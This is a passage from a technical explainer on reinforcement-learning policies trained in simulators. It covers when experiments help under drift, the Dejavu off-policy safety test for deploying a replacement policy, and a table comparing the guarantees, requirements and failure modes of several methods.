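Experiments don't always improve return. If nothing has changed since the simulator was fitted, no strategy beats the simulator's best policy, and trying a worse action only lowers return. If the current policy's data are enough to identify the new best action and the drift has ended, refitting is enough. Experiments can help when those data don't show the change, or when the drift continues and refitting lags behind it.

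In simulations of vending machines, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few percent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, running experiments worked best in most cases. Unlimited exploration could end in bankruptcy. The simulations test the theory's logic rather than its fit to a real business.

### Testing a new policy on an old policy's records

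The third use combines simulated training with a safety test that does not use the simulator. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, consider a company that already runs a safe policy and has trained a replacement in a simulator. Each step has a cost, such as 1 for a safety violation. Before the replacement takes any real action, the company wants to know whether the new policy's expected total cost is below a limit.

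The Dejavu method reuses the old policy's real records. It multiplies the cost at each step by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded actions up to that point, divided by the old policy's probability of taking them. The average weighted cost equals, in expectation, the new policy's real cost.

The test is a series of imaginary bets against the claim that the new policy's cost is at or above the limit. An imaginary gambler starts with capital of 1 and gains when a recorded run has a low weighted cost. If the claim is true, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The company deploys the new policy when the capital reaches 1/α. The company can check the capital after every batch of records without weakening the guarantee, which isn't possible with Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed number of runs.

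A company that keeps retraining its agent will run many such tests. Tangri and Calliess divide the permitted error probability among these tests so that the total stays fixed. In their experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10%, no matter how many updates follow.

This method also uses the simulation lemma, but to bound the amount of data needed instead of the return. The test needs more recorded runs when the new policy's real cost is close to the cost limit. With the paper's settings for one robot task and a cost limit of 5, the formula gives an average of at least about 2,100 recorded runs for a policy with a real cost of 4, and at least 420 for one with no cost.

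Suppose the developer trains the new policy to a simulated cost of 4. If the simulator understates the cost by 0.5, the real cost is 4.5, and the minimum doubles to about 4,200 runs. If it overstates the cost by 0.5, the minimum falls to about 1,400. Only an optimistic simulator therefore increases the number of runs needed. If it understates the cost by more than 1, the policy is unsafe and can pass only through the test's small permitted error, however many runs the developer collects. A pessimistic simulator may instead produce an overcautious policy that earns less reward.

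Dejavu certifies cost, not reward, so a policy can pass the test and still earn less reward than the old one. But a company could define each step's cost as 1 minus its reward, and the same test would certify a minimum return.

The method works best when the new policy stays close to the old one. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 50 steps, and the new one chooses the first action 51% of the time. A run that takes the first action at every step has a weight of 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights at about this level. Their guarantee assumes that the cap never takes effect, because capping underestimates the new policy's cost.

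In the experiments, the average weight should have been 1, but the cap reduced it to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three tasks. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step, the first task's cost, which had a limit of 5, could be understated by as much as 20 points. The guarantee therefore did not strictly apply, although violations stayed within the promised rate in separate tests of the deployed policies.

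The three tasks used one simulated environment as a deliberately optimistic simulator and another as the "real" system. Dejavu earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that trained directly in the "real" system earned the most but often broke the cost limit. Dejavu needed a lot of data to be this cautious, averaging about 9.6 million, 8.7 million and 0.8 million steps in the "real" system on the three tasks.

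The refund company couldn't use the method as it stands for its first agent, because it doesn't know how likely its clerks are to choose each action. It could use the method for later versions, once an agent that passed ordinary trials is handling claims. The claims would have to be independent and the live system stable, since Tangri and Calliess assume both.

### The guarantees compared

| Method | What it guarantees | What it requires | How it fails |
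|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma | A limit on every policy's evaluation error, and on policy loss | The largest transition and reward errors over all states and actions | Nobody can measure them, and one bad screen makes the limit useless |
| Averaged simulation lemma | A limit on one policy's evaluation error | Average errors on the states that this policy visits | Training produces a policy that visits other states |
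| Penalized simulated return | A lower limit on the real return of whichever policy training selects | A valid upper limit on the simulator's error at each step | Networks trained on the same records share a mistake, so the penalty is too small |
| DreamGym's theorem | A real gain after an update with a large enough simulated gain | Very small worst-case errors and a very small policy change | The penalties exceed the largest possible return |
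| Real trials | A fixed policy's value to within 5% of the scale, with 95% confidence | About 738 independent real runs | The trials themselves do harm, miss rare disasters or go out of date |
| Exploration transfer | A nearly optimal real policy after a polynomial number of real runs | A very accurate simulator, known rewards and freedom to explore | Nobody can check the condition, and the guaranteed number of runs is impractical |
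| Budgeted experiments | An expected real loss within the budget, plus an allowance for simulator error | Random assignment and a simulator that is roughly right about the tested actions | A tested action has become much more costly since the last update |
| Safety test on old records | A fixed limit on the probability of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the cost limit | A safe old policy with known action probabilities, a similar new policy and a stable environment | The policies differ too much, so the test needs too much data or the cap hides costs |
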